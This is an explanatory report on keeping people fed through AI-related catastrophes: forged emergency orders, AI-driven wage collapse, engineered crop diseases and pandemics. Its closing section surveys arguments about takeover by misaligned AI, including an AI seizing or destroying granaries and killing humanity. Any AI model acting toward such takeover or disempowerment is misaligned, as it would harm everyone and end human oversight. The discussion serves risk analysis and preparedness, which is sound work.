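The strongest method uses a secret key that the two sides shared in advance. The sender's computer combines the message with the key to produce a short string of characters, called an authentication code, and sends the code with the message. The receiver's computer repeats the calculation. If anyone has altered a single letter, the codes will not match, and an attacker without the key cannot work out the right code. Each message also needs a date or number, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order and resend it days later.

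A shared key is risky for broadcasts because a thief who steals it from one of 100 towns can forge orders to the other 99. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The regional office keeps a private key that creates signatures, and every town gets a matching public key that can only check them. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it would add less than two seconds to the 53-second page. Signing also leaves the message readable, which is useful because amateur radio rules in the United States and many other countries forbid codes that obscure a message's meaning.

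Paper can do much of the same job where there is no working computer. Suppose each town has a sealed sheet with a numbered row of code words for each day, with a different word for each important order. On one row, "send lorries to the north silo" might be HERON and "send lorries to the south silo" might be CANDLE. An attacker who overhears HERON learns nothing about the word for the south silo, and the next day's row is different. A single password for all orders would be much weaker, since anyone who overheard it could attach it to an order of their own. When the sheets run out, somebody has to replace them by hand.

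A call-back is simpler still. The person who receives an important order hangs up and contacts the sender's office, using a number or radio frequency from a printed list, never one given in the message. This defeats most impostors, but not one who controls the telephone exchange and can answer the return call. Confirming the order by a second route, such as a shortwave station or a courier, makes this deception much harder.

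None of these methods helps ordinary households, which won't have a code sheet and shouldn't be expected to check a signature. Households can rely on people they know. A town clerk, a pharmacist and a head teacher could check each bulletin against the town's code sheet, sign a printed copy and pin it to the usual notice board. Two signatures would be better than one, since one person can be wrong, frightened or corrupt. Radio announcers could then tell listeners to treat any unusual instruction as unconfirmed until it appears on the board.

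Officials also need to decide which messages to check before sending. A warning to stay away from a fallen power line can go out at once, because a false one would do little harm. An order to move grain, open a valve or abandon a town needs to be checked first. An instruction to boil water falls somewhere in between, because a city that boiled its water over open fires would use a lot of wood.

### Food and power under false orders

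Food distribution is an easy target because it depends on a few daily decisions. In the earlier example of a city of one million, one believable order that sent all 30 grain lorries to an empty silo would deprive the city of a day's food. A forged announcement that rations were about to stop could do more damage. If a quarter of the population took two weeks' grain at once, they would remove 2,100 tonnes, enough to feed the whole city for three and a half days.

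Forged messages would continue to do damage after people discovered them. Drivers might refuse genuine orders, and farmers might ignore real advice about what to plant. Towns with spare grain would have a good excuse to keep it, since they could say the request to share it was probably forged. An attacker who cannot reach the grain could therefore still stop it from moving with only a handful of forgeries.

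Engineers would face a similar problem when restarting the grid, because operators have to coordinate every step. During the 2025 Iberian blackout, transmission operators stayed in touch through direct calls, automatic notices and email, according to Power Peak Digest. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that several distribution companies and large grid users still had problems communicating with each other, even though nobody was forging messages. Suppose a restart takes 200 instructions in sequence. If each took three minutes to give and confirm, the restart would take 10 hours. If staff stopped trusting their phones and needed an hour to confirm each instruction in person, it would take more than eight days, and the batteries in most substations would run down long before then.

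Most of the equipment bought for nuclear winter would be just as useful in an AI catastrophe. Battery radios, FM transmitters with their own fuel, shortwave stations and printed manuals carry over best, because they need no internet and few other services. Satellite phones are a good supplement but shouldn't be the only option. Most plans would have to add the code sheets, keys and call-back lists. These cost very little compared with a transmitter, and officials could deliver them in the same envelope as the ration cards and the list of silos. They would have to arrive before the disaster, because a code sheet sent afterward over an untrusted network would be no more trustworthy than any other message on it.

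## Economic collapse caused by AI while harvests continue

A family with no money can go hungry even when lorries are running and shops have bread. AI could cause this on a large scale by destroying wages, setting off a financial crash, disabling payments, or cutting the tax revenue that governments need to help. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI alongside war, pandemics and volcanoes as a possible cause of a sudden shock to the food system. Most research on such shocks is about producing food, which would not be the problem here. The plans for storing food and sharing it out would be more useful.

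### How people starve when there is enough food

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981). In Sen's theory, each person has an *endowment*, which is whatever they own, including their ability to work. They can use it to get food and other goods by growing crops, selling things, earning wages or claiming state benefits. Their *entitlement* is every combination of goods they could get in these ways. If no combination includes enough food, they starve unless someone gives them some.

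A person's entitlement can shrink because they lose part of their endowment, for example by falling ill or selling their land. It can also shrink because the same endowment buys less. A translator replaced by AI still has her skills, but nobody will pay for them. The form of payment matters too. A farm labourer paid in cash is in danger when food prices rise, while a share-cropper who keeps part of the rice harvest can eat it.

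Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, according to the economist Osmani. Sen added up harvests and imports and found that Bengal had about 9% more food per person in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending and speculation had made rice prices rise much faster than rural wages. By 1943 a farm labourer's wage bought only about a third as much grain as in 1939–40. At the worst point, a barber's fee for a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941.

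Losses varied widely by occupation. In a survey that Sen used, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of peasants and share-croppers. In Calcutta, special schemes guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. The government bought rice in the countryside to supply the city, and rural prices rose further.

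Other historians doubt that Bengal had enough food. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, argues that the shortage was real, and that the British war cabinet knew about it but would not spare the ships to relieve it. He notes that two official searches for hoarded rice in 1943 found very little surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 involved rice. Prices also stayed fairly high after the next good harvest, when the release of any large hoards should have lowered them.

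Ó Gráda's evidence against large hoards is strong, but it is compatible with much of Sen's theory. Ó Gráda also found that the size of the fall in farm output did not explain which districts had the most deaths. The disagreement matters more for judging what relief would have helped. If Bengal was short of rice, giving labourers money would have driven prices higher unless someone also brought in grain. An AI-driven collapse with normal harvests might fit Sen's theory better than Bengal did, and giving people money would help much more.

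### When wages fall by 60%

The effect of a fall in wages depends on how much of its income a family was already spending on food. The share of its usual food that it can still buy is

share = (remaining wages − unavoidable bills) ÷ cost of usual food

The table applies this to two families of four that each lose 60% of their wages while food prices stay the same. The cheapest diet for each family is 72 kg of grain or similar food a month, which provides 2,100 kcal per person a day.

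| | Family in a rich country | Family in a poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Wages before the fall | $4,000 | $200 |
| Wages after the fall | $1,600 | $80 |
| Unavoidable bills | $1,300 | $20 |
| Left for food | $300 | $60 |
| Cost of usual food | $800 | $120 |
| **Share of usual food they can buy** | **38%** | **50%** |
| Cost of the cheapest diet | $144 | $72 |
| **Share of the cheapest diet they can buy** | **All of it** | **83%** |

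*Monthly figures, for illustration.*

The family in the rich country loses more of its usual food but can live on rice, flour and beans, while the family in the poor country goes hungry because it was already eating cheaply. Freezing food prices would not help, since they haven't changed. An extra $12 a month would let the poor family afford the cheapest diet, and doing the same for a million such families would cost $12 million a month.

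Prices might not stay level, however. In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen explained that famines can happen in booms as well as slumps. In a slump, people lose their incomes, and food may even get cheaper. In a boom, one group gets richer and buys more food, which raises the price for everyone else. The Bengal famine happened during a boom, when war spending raised incomes in Calcutta but left out most rural workers.

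AI could produce either kind. If it made some countries much richer while workers elsewhere lost their jobs, the richer countries might buy more meat and biofuel, pushing up the price of grain. After a 20% rise, the poorer family could afford 69% of the cheapest diet, down from 83%.

### Lost wages

By December 2026, no country had suffered an economic collapse because of AI. The simplest way one could happen is for AI to take over work faster than people can find new jobs.

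Many economists think AI is unlikely to cause an economic collapse, with good reason. Most jobs combine many tasks, and a company that automates some of them may still need the worker for the rest. Reorganising a business takes years. When goods get cheaper, customers have more to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, but most people still have jobs. Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years.

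The farming example is less reassuring than it looks, because the change took a century and the machines that replaced farm workers could not do the new factory and office jobs. AI might be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones. It has also improved a great deal since Acemoglu made his estimate. Still, AI may be able to do a job without replacing the people who do it, and automation has never cut a whole country's wages by 60% within a few years.

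A famine would not require a fall in average wages. Bengal's economy was growing during the 1943 famine. The Philippines has well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, and their wages also support shopkeepers, drivers and relatives. If AI took most of that work in two or three years, national income might fall only modestly while many of these people lost nearly everything. The best warning signs would be job losses in particular occupations and falls in their wages relative to the local price of staple food.

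### A financial crash or a payment failure

Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies and data centres. If they lost confidence, share prices could crash, banks could stop lending, and importers might not get the short-term credit they use to buy grain. AI could also help someone attack banks or card networks, which would leave families unable to spend the money in their accounts.

Recent evidence about the food industry is fairly encouraging. The UK National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) found that businesses had kept food available through COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and the 2025 cyberattacks on Marks and Spencer and Co-op, mostly with little government help. The attacks on European supermarket freezers spoiled food, but customers could still pay for what remained.

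These cases provide little evidence about what would happen if incomes collapsed. Food companies responded quickly partly because they had a commercial reason to keep selling, and they would have no commercial reason to supply people who cannot pay.

### Lost tax revenue

Sen argued that rich countries avoid famine mainly because of social security, rather than high average wealth. He thought that without benefits, unemployment in Britain and America around 1980 would have caused widespread starvation. AI could weaken this protection because governments depend heavily on taxing work. In rich countries, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, mostly from wages. A 60% fall in wages would therefore cut total tax revenue by around 30%, just as many more people needed help.

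The money would not necessarily disappear. If AI kept output high, more income would go to the owners of companies, and governments could tax profits, land or sales instead of wages. This would work well for a country that is home to profitable AI companies, but less well for the Philippines, which would lose the wages and could not easily tax profits in California. Governments might also feel less pressure to help people whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

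No government had lost revenue to AI on this scale by December 2026. If one did, it would probably have time to change its taxes, because wages would take years to fall that far, but a financial crash could cut revenue within months.

### Two models of how trouble spreads

Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025), in *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, estimate how an economic loss in one country spreads through trade. Each country in the model has a capacity, which is its GDP plus the size of its net exports or imports. When a country loses a fraction *x* of its capacity, each of its trading partners loses

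loss = value of trade × αx ÷ (α + 2x − 1)

α controls how easily losses spread. If α is 10 and a country loses 10% of its capacity, a partner that trades $100 billion with it loses about $10.9 billion. The partner's loss spreads in the same way, and some of the damage returns to the first country.

The researchers chose α to match the recession of 2007 to 2009, leaving out countries that gained. The model's predictions explained about two-thirds of the variation in countries' losses. The researchers then applied the model to a war in which India loses 2.7% of its capacity and Pakistan loses 11.6%, and estimated a worldwide loss of $812 billion. If each lost 37.5% of its capacity, or $1.74 trillion together, the world would lose $4.4 trillion. If other countries could move all their trade with India and Pakistan elsewhere, the losses would not spread.

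A user could enter an AI-related crash as the first loss, but would have to guess its size. The model also cannot represent a country gaining, although an AI boom or crash would probably leave some countries better off. Despite its title, it covers trade in goods and contains no banks or payment systems. Most importantly, it measures money rather than hunger, and a billion dollars taken from shareholders' savings would cause far fewer deaths than a billion taken from labourers' wages.

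The food trade model by Jehn and colleagues leaves out money. It starts with 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. If a country's yields fall by 30%, the model cuts all its exports by 30%. In the model, most countries lose between 50% and 100% of their imports after a nuclear war with 37 Tg of soot, and between 25% and 50% after infrastructure loss. With normal harvests, the model would show normal trade even if half the importing countries were bankrupt.

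In one of its tests that is still relevant, the researchers removed countries from the wheat network to see when it would collapse. Removing them at random weakened it slowly, but removing the most active exporters made it collapse after 10% to 20% of them had gone. Exporters could stop selling because of a credit failure or an export ban as well as a bad harvest. Jehn's newspaper-style opinion piece, *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, urges governments to agree on emergency trade rules in advance. Such rules would be as useful in a financial crash as in a nuclear winter, particularly if they covered credit for poor importers.

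### What kept people fed in Argentina, Cuba and Sri Lanka

Argentina is the closest historical example. In December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week to stop a run on the banks, and soon afterwards defaulted on its debts. Unemployment passed 20%, and by late 2002 more than half of the population was poor. Farms still produced far more food than Argentines could eat, but children in Tucumán province died of malnutrition.

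Most people got by through improvisation and state support. Provinces that had run out of pesos paid their staff in small bonds, which shops accepted as money. Neighbours set up barter clubs and soup kitchens. In 2002 the government began paying 150 pesos a month to unemployed heads of households, and about two million people received it. Many citizens could not afford to eat what the country harvested, but new taxes on exports, including soybeans and grain, helped to fund these payments.

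Cuba lost most of its imports when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993. Average food intake fell from about 2,900 kcal a day to under 1,900. Cuban farms also lost fuel and fertiliser, so lost income was not the only cause. Ration books gave every household some basic food at very low prices, and the state kept paying many workers whose factories had stopped. There was no mass starvation, but more than 50,000 people developed nerve damage that doctors linked partly to poor diets. The government gave vitamins to the whole population.

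A plan that counts only calories can leave people short of vitamins and minerals. ALLFED describes a study of cheap diets for poor countries after a global shock, which found that people would lack enough calcium, iodine and vitamin B12. Adding nutrients to staple foods would reduce some of these shortages, and it would be just as useful in an economic collapse for families who could afford only rice.

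Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022, and food prices nearly doubled in a year. Food was also scarcer because a ban on chemical fertiliser had already damaged the rice harvest. India lent money for food, fuel and medicine, but many families skipped meals. The government rationed petrol by giving each vehicle a QR code. This shortened the queues, but the system relied on smartphones and a central database and would not have worked if the networks had failed.

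Each of these countries was in crisis while most of the world was not, so Argentina could still sell its exports abroad and Sri Lanka could borrow from a neighbour. In a worldwide collapse, countries would need to rely much more on their own stocks and plans.

### How prepared the United Kingdom is

The UK produces food worth about 60% of what it eats, and it has largely left private companies to manage disruptions. The National Audit Office concluded in September 2026 that this had worked so far, but that the government had not done enough to prepare for a catastrophe. Defra, the department responsible for food, has a general plan for disruptions, but food companies have neither seen it nor helped to write it. Defra last took part in an exercise involving a severe loss of food in 2023. That exercise led to a recommendation for detailed emergency plans in several sectors, but Defra decided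 that a full plan for food would cost too much for the level of risk and is writing a more basic one.

Unlike Norway's government, Defra would also lack the power to tell supermarkets what to do in an emergency. Local emergency planners have few resources for distributing food and may struggle to identify the people who need it most. The government is starting to fix some of this. In May 2026 Defra increased its food resilience team from the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff to 16.5, and it plans to work with shops and local planners on distributing food to vulnerable people.

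The cost of direct help can be roughly estimated from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Defra spent £200 million on delivering 4.7 million food boxes, or about £43 each. Sending one box a week to a tenth of the UK's roughly 28 million households would cost about £120 million a week, or £6 billion a year. This is around 4% of what households spend on food, so the UK could afford it unless its tax revenue had collapsed too.

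The audit's examples of catastrophes that could cause food shortages include a national power outage, a pandemic and a nuclear accident, but not a collapse in incomes. If incomes collapsed, the UK's main protection would be its benefits system, which the audit does not examine. If separate departments wrote the food plan and the benefits plan, both could easily leave out people who have lost their wages but do not yet qualify for help.

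### Plans for sharing food and plans for making more

Public food stocks would also work well in this scenario, and they could be smaller than those for a nuclear winter because farmers would refill them every year. If a million people could afford only two-thirds of the grain they needed, supplying the rest would take 200 tonnes a day, or 73,000 tonnes a year. At $300 a tonne, that would cost about $22 per person a year before transport and storage. Buying the grain would also help farmers, who might plant less if their customers had no money.

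India's government already buys grain from farmers at guaranteed prices and gives about 800 million people 5 kg each a month. That provides almost 600 kcal a day, more than a quarter of what an adult needs. However, many of the shops that hand out the grain check people's fingerprints over a network, so they would need a paper alternative if the network failed.

Rationing plans made for nuclear winter would help here only if the rations are free or very cheap. In a nuclear winter, a ration card mainly stops people with money from buying too much. A card that lets someone buy 10 kg of rice at the normal price is useless to a person with no income. The lists of silos and lorries in distribution plans would still be useful, but officials would also need a way to find families who have just lost their incomes, including those who have never claimed benefits.

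Price controls are riskier. When Bengal's government set a maximum price for rice in August 1943, many dealers closed or could not find rice to sell at that price. The legal maximum was 30 rupees a maund (about 37 kg), but Ó Gráda describes black-market prices of 40 rupees in Calcutta and up to 80 in the east. A price limit works much better if the government has enough grain to sell at that price. The limit could then help in a boom famine, when richer buyers are pushing prices up.

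The foods developed for nuclear winter would add little. Seaweed, at up to $500 a dry tonne, would cost more than wheat, which has usually sold for $200 to $300 a tonne in recent years. Single-cell protein is even less affordable for a family that cannot afford rice. ALLFED reports that protein from microbes fed on hydrogen, along with synthetic fats, is approaching the cost of butter, powdered egg and powdered whey. Relocating crops and building greenhouses would also help little, as would be the case after infrastructure loss.

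Most nuclear winter plans don't include income support. A government could arrange in advance for payments to start automatically when regional wages or employment fall by a certain amount, so that families don't have to wait for a new law. The payments should reach everyone who has lost their income. Bengal's schemes protected workers the government considered important to the war, and helped make rice unaffordable for people outside them.

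The payments also need to work when banks and card networks fail. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target for letting people buy food, medicine and fuel by card while the network is down, with shops collecting the money later. Paper vouchers would also work, without electronics. Shopkeepers would have to trust the government to honour them, and printers would have to make them hard to forge. A town could print them in advance and store them with its ration cards, and local shops could practise accepting them for a day each year.

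## Engineered pandemics and crop diseases

AI might make it easier to create both crop diseases and human pandemics, which call for very different preparations. If a disease destroyed crops but power stations kept running, the main defence would be single-cell protein, which would be useless in a long power failure. A severe pandemic could keep power station staff at home even if crops were unharmed. Food plans would achieve little in that case unless the people who run waterworks, mills and lorries could work without catching the disease.

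Several major AI developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. The review also finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk. The developers' failure to rule out such help does not show that it is likely, and answering questions about biology is easier than doing the laboratory work a weapon requires. New diseases also arise naturally, so the case for preparing does not depend on AI alone.

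### Losing one crop

Most plant diseases attack one crop or a few related ones. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize harvest, because most of the country's maize shared a trait that made it vulnerable. Seed companies switched to other types, and losses soon fell. About a million people died in the famine that followed Ireland's potato blight in the 1840s, because poor families relied on potatoes and could not afford other food.

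The world as a whole could lose any one staple crop without running short of calories. Redirecting feed and fuel crops to people would add about 70% to the food supply, so the world could lose 41% of all crop calories, more than any single crop supplies, and still have as much food as today (0.59 × 1.70 = 1.00).

Importing countries would suffer most of the harm. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that maize provides about 49% of the calories US farms produce. Americans eat or waste only about 27% of the total and export another 27%. If a disease killed all the maize, Americans could still feed themselves from the other half, but they might have little left to export. Importing countries might also refuse grain or seed they needed because it could carry the disease, though flour and cooking oil would be safer to trade.

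The cheapest defence is a reserve of seed for several crops and varieties, with inspectors who can spot a new disease early. Preparations for moving cold-tolerant crops would help a little because, as in a nuclear winter, farmers would have to plant something unfamiliar within a season. However, an attacker could release another disease against the replacement crop, which would make foods that need no crops much more valuable.

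### If every crop died

Richards examined whether the United States could survive the most extreme version of this disaster, in which every crop dies at once and nobody can grow plants outdoors again. In the main scenario, Americans also cannot fish, use wood or other wild plants, or trade with other countries. But the disaster injures nobody, and power lines, pipelines and factories keep working. Richards chose these assumptions to find the limits of what a country could survive, and does not present them as a forecast.

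How long food stocks would last depends heavily on the month. US stocks are lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. They would then last 21 to 22 months if people ate an average of 2,100 kcal a day, stopped using edible crops for feed and fuel, and cut consumer waste from about 33% to 13%. In December, after the harvests, stocks would last almost 70 months.

Stored crops account for 617 days of the September food supply. Stored animal products add 24 days. Livestock adds another 44, if people can slaughter 90% of the chickens, half the pigs and a quarter of the cattle before the animals starve. The estimate ignores food in people's homes but assumes that rationing starts immediately, and Richards treats these simplifications as roughly cancelling out.

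That may be too generous, because delay would use up food quickly. In the nine months from December to September, ordinary use, including exports, animal feed and fuel, shrinks the stock by about 48 months of emergency rations. Each month of normal use would consume about five months of these rations. A government that took two months to agree on a rationing plan in the autumn could lose almost half its September supply.

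### Food from natural gas

Most ways of producing food without outdoor crops would need far more energy or materials than the United States has. Growing crops under artificial light would take almost seven times the country's annual electricity production, even with no losses. Greenhouses that filter the air to keep a disease out would take about 125% of that production. Making synthetic fat would use only about 7% of US natural gas, but it requires glycerol, which American producers get from biodiesel made from crops.

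Microbes fed on natural gas look much more practical, and companies already sell them as animal feed. The bacteria grow in steel tanks of water and mineral nutrients and feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Machines then separate the cells from the water, heat them to make them safe for people, and dry them.

Feeding the whole US population this way would take about 16% of the country's annual gas production, 6% of its electricity, and more than 700 factories, each producing 100,000 tonnes a year and costing about $753 million. Richards puts the total cost at around $530 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. Building the equipment would use about half of a year's US stainless steel production.

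These microbes would not make a complete diet, because current products are mostly protein and people would need some vitamins and essential fats from other sources. If trees or dead wood were available, sugar made from wood could supply up to about a third of the calories. Converted ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could make enough of it in a year to provide 52% of US calories, which is more than people could safely eat as part of this diet. Fungi grown on the sugar could supply some of the missing nutrients.

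### Building the factories in time

Standard formulas that estimate building time from cost suggest 16 to 24 months for a factory of this price, but they are based on simpler plants. Richards therefore worked on a detailed schedule with Synonym Bio, which helps develop biological factories. Under that schedule, the first factory would take almost 50 months and a later one about 42. Skipping permits and speeding up engineering, deliveries and testing might reduce these times to 28.8 and 22.4 months.

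| Time to build | September stocks (22 months) | September stocks with extra fish and wood sugar (26 months) | December stocks (70 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 months (rushed, using experience from earlier factories) | −0.4 | +3.6 | +48 |
| 28.8 months (rushed, first of its kind) | −6.8 | −2.8 | +41 |
| 42 months (normal pace, using earlier experience) | −20 | −16 | +28 |
| 50 months (normal pace, first of its kind) | −28 | −24 | +20 |

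*Months of food left when the factories are ready. A minus sign means that the food runs out first.*

The middle column is probably the fairest guide to a crop disease in September, since fish and trees would survive it. Even in that case, the country would run out of food almost three months early unless engineers already had experience building such a factory. The rushed schedules may also be optimistic, since Richards expects some of their assumptions to be unrealistic if the country has to build hundreds of factories at once. Ford made 50,000 ventilators at a car parts plant within five months of the start of COVID-19, but building a chemical works is a much larger project.

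People could try to close the gap by eating less. Stretching 22 months of food over 28.8 months would leave each person about 1,600 kcal a day. That would cause serious hunger, because the 2,100 kcal ration already assumes that adults have slimmed down to the lowest healthy weight. Opening some factories early would help.

Building one factory before a disaster would provide experience that saves 6.4 months in the rushed schedules. Storing 6.4 months of grain for 332 million people would take about 39 million tonnes and cost roughly $10 billion, at $200 to $300 a tonne. One full-sized factory would cost less than a tenth as much, and its owners could sell the protein as animal feed in the meantime. They would need to share the drawings and train engineers from elsewhere, or the experience would not speed up construction of the other 700 factories.

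Early warning would also help. Richards estimates that the country could have about 100 months of stored crops by December if inspectors found the disease in September but most maize and soybeans survived until harvest. Rationing during the autumn would save part of that, and the harvest would supply the rest.

### Countries with less gas

The United States is one of the easiest countries to feed in this way. It has about 4% of the world's people but produces about a quarter of the world's natural gas. If feeding Americans takes 16% of that gas, then 4% of the world's gas feeds 4% of its people, and feeding everyone would take roughly all of it, leaving none for heating, electricity or fertiliser. Most other large countries also have much less stored food per person.

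Microbes can grow on hydrogen instead, and electricity can make hydrogen from water. ALLFED reports that these microbes turn a little over 10% of the energy into food. At 10%, one person's food would take about 24 kWh of electricity a day, more than twice the current world average electricity use per person. Industrial food could therefore feed some countries after a total loss of crops, but not the whole world. After a smaller loss, it could supply protein in places where people still had potatoes or rice.

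All of this depends on intact industry. A crop disease would not damage the gas pipelines, but someone able to engineer one might also attack the grid that powers the factories. Seaweed and hand farming, which work without electricity, would then be useful again, although farmers would still need crops that the disease could not kill. Factories that generated their own electricity from the gas already piped to them would be harder to shut down.

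### Too few people to run the water supply

In a pandemic, fields and factories survive but may sit unused. A flu pandemic could disrupt 40% of the workforce as people fall ill or stay home to care for their families, according to FEMA, the US emergency management agency. An engineered virus might be much worse, perhaps spreading as easily as measles and killing a large share of the people it infected.

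Fear can stop work even where few people are ill. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because farmers feared infection. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a small example of what an extreme pandemic could do. During COVID-19, which was far less deadly than Ebola, a third of US water utilities had staff shortages that affected operations, and US meat processing fell by as much as 40%.

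A few skilled jobs are especially important. Power station operators share control rooms, and one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. If each of *n* people on a shift has a chance *p* of infection in a given week, the chance of losing the shift that week is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For six people who each have a 5% chance, this is about 26%. If protection reduced each person's chance to 0.5%, this would fall to about 3%. Few outsiders could replace these operators at short notice, so protecting them matters far more than protecting a typical group of the same size.

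Failures can also make each other worse. People who lose running water cannot wash their hands properly or stay at home, so more of them catch the disease, including more of the workers who keep the water running.

### Respirators and clean air

Ordinary disposable masks would probably not protect indoor workers against a virus that spread like measles. These workers would need tight-fitting reusable respirators, or powered ones that blow filtered air into a hood or mask. Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many of these respirators the United States would need in the first three months, counting only essential workers who cannot work from home.

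| | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators needed for 27 million vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| Those stockpiles plus stock held by makers, shops and private workplaces | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

The number of vital workers is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 14 million to about 45 million. The low estimate assumes that shops and restaurants close and that workers deliver food to people's homes. Even the low estimate of need exceeds the high estimate of supply, so the finding of a shortage is fairly secure.

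The shortage would be cheap to fix in advance. Reusable respirators cost about $25 to $50 each, so buying the missing 26 million would cost between $650 million and $1.3 billion, about as much as one or two protein factories. Storage and spare filters would add to the total, and some high-risk workers would need powered respirators at $1,000 to $2,000 each.

If a pandemic came first, the best use of the national stockpile might be to protect the workers who make more respirators. Keeping that industry running, along with the electricity, deliveries and communications it needs, would take about 270,000 respirators, and the stockpile holds around 440,000. Most of the other usable respirators are in workplaces such as paint shops and factories, so governments would need a plan for finding and moving them.

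Cleaning the air would protect workers who have no suitable respirator, but it would be slow to arrange. Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience*, studied improvised filters, including filters taken from coal plants and boxes made by taping filters around a household fan. Their target was ten times as much clean air as COVID-19 guidance recommended. Reaching it in vital workplaces around the world would take about five years. North America and northern and eastern Europe could come close within about one year, which would still be too late for the first wave. Ng and colleagues therefore recommend research before a pandemic into other methods, such as disinfecting the air with ultraviolet light or glycol vapours.

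### Living at work, and other contingency plans

Besides distributing respirators and adapting workplaces, Mulhall and colleagues recommend that employers plan to house vital workers on site. Some American workers lived at water plants, power facilities and factories for up to a month during COVID-19. A second team could quarantine at home and then replace the first. Employers would need to provide good housing and generous pay. Migrant farm workers caught COVID-19 in crowded employer housing, and a lockdown at a Chinese iPhone factory with 200,000 employees led to protests.

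Employers could also train workers to do each other's essential jobs. Sharing tasks among existing staff, instead of bringing in new people who might be infected, could double the labour available at the peak of an outbreak. Governments could ban utilities from cutting off customers who cannot pay. By one estimate, such bans could have reduced US COVID-19 infections by 9% and deaths by 15%.

Plans like these cost little until someone has to use them, but a plan to distribute 7 million respirators still leaves most of the workers without one. ALLFED's *Protecting against vital worker shortages in extreme pandemics* mentions simple models suggesting that planning may be at least as cost-effective as stockpiling. These models are weak grounds for choosing plans over equipment, because they are rough and ALLFED wants funding to do this planning.

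Mulhall and colleagues also interviewed only eight people and looked mainly at food, water, energy, telecommunications and protective equipment. They say logistics and healthcare need more attention. The gap in logistics matters for food because a grain mill with healthy staff cannot deliver its flour if the lorry drivers are ill.

### Food plans that avoid crowds

Some food plans could make a pandemic worse. Moving a quarter of a city's people to farming areas would carry the disease there, and crowded ration queues would spread it. Home delivery would be safer but would need more drivers.

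The most useful preparation would be storing food at home, since it lets people stay away from shops. At 0.6 kg a day, three months of grain weighs 54 kg per person. Public stocks would also help if governments protected the people who distribute them. In the earlier example, 30 lorries bring a day's grain into a city of one million. Even if 500 people had to load, drive, mill and deliver it, giving each of them a $50 respirator would cost $25,000.

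Industrial food would offer little protection, because harvests would not fail at first and the factories would also need skilled operators. If worker absences shut down power and water, wood gas generators and shortwave radios would become useful, and Mulhall and colleagues include both in their fallback plans. Hand farming would be much harder to rely on. The estimates of what farms could produce without industry leave out labour shortages, and replacing tractors with cattle and hand tools takes more workers when fewer are healthy or willing to work. Helping operators, drivers and farmers keep working safely would reduce the need for hand farming.

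## Takeover by misaligned AI

Stored grain and respirators work against a virus partly because a virus does not target them. A misaligned AI trying to take power might, and if it succeeded, it could control who gets food. Many people who worry about takeover therefore think resilience is irrelevant to it, and they are probably right about a successful takeover by AI systems that no longer need human workers. Their argument is much weaker for an attempt that fails after doing a lot of damage, and for the years in which AI still depends on human industry.

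### The irrelevance argument

In 2026 a study asked experts how to strengthen human resilience in the age of AI, and one of them objected to the question. The reply, published as Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), complains that the survey took the continued existence of humans for granted, although many experts fear that AI will end it, either quickly or gradually. The argument behind this complaint has four premises:

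1. *A hostile AI would adapt.* Soot blocks the sun over a country with full granaries just as it does over one with empty granaries. An AI could locate the granaries and destroy them, or take them over.
2. *Its power might never end.* A food plan for nuclear winter has to last only until the sunlight returns. An AI that could repair itself and stop rivals from emerging might stay in power indefinitely.
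3. *It would probably kill everyone,* which would leave nobody to feed.
4. *Any survivors would have lost control of their future.* They might eat well and still have no say in what happened to them or their descendants.

Whether the fourth premise matters depends on what the preparations are for. If the aim is to prevent deaths, keeping people alive and fed is a success, whoever is in charge. But permanently losing control could be nearly as bad as extinction if the aim is to protect humanity's long-term future. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and *permanent disempowerment*, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain real influence over civilisation's direction.

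Few other catastrophes fit the argument so well. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) thought that every potential global catastrophe it knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, was much more likely to leave survivors than to cause extinction.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors

The best-known defenders of the third premise are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this process will produce goals that nobody chose. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more energy, land and material, so they expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, to take what people need to live, even if it hated no one. Soares said on the podcast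 Clearer Thinking that if such systems don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

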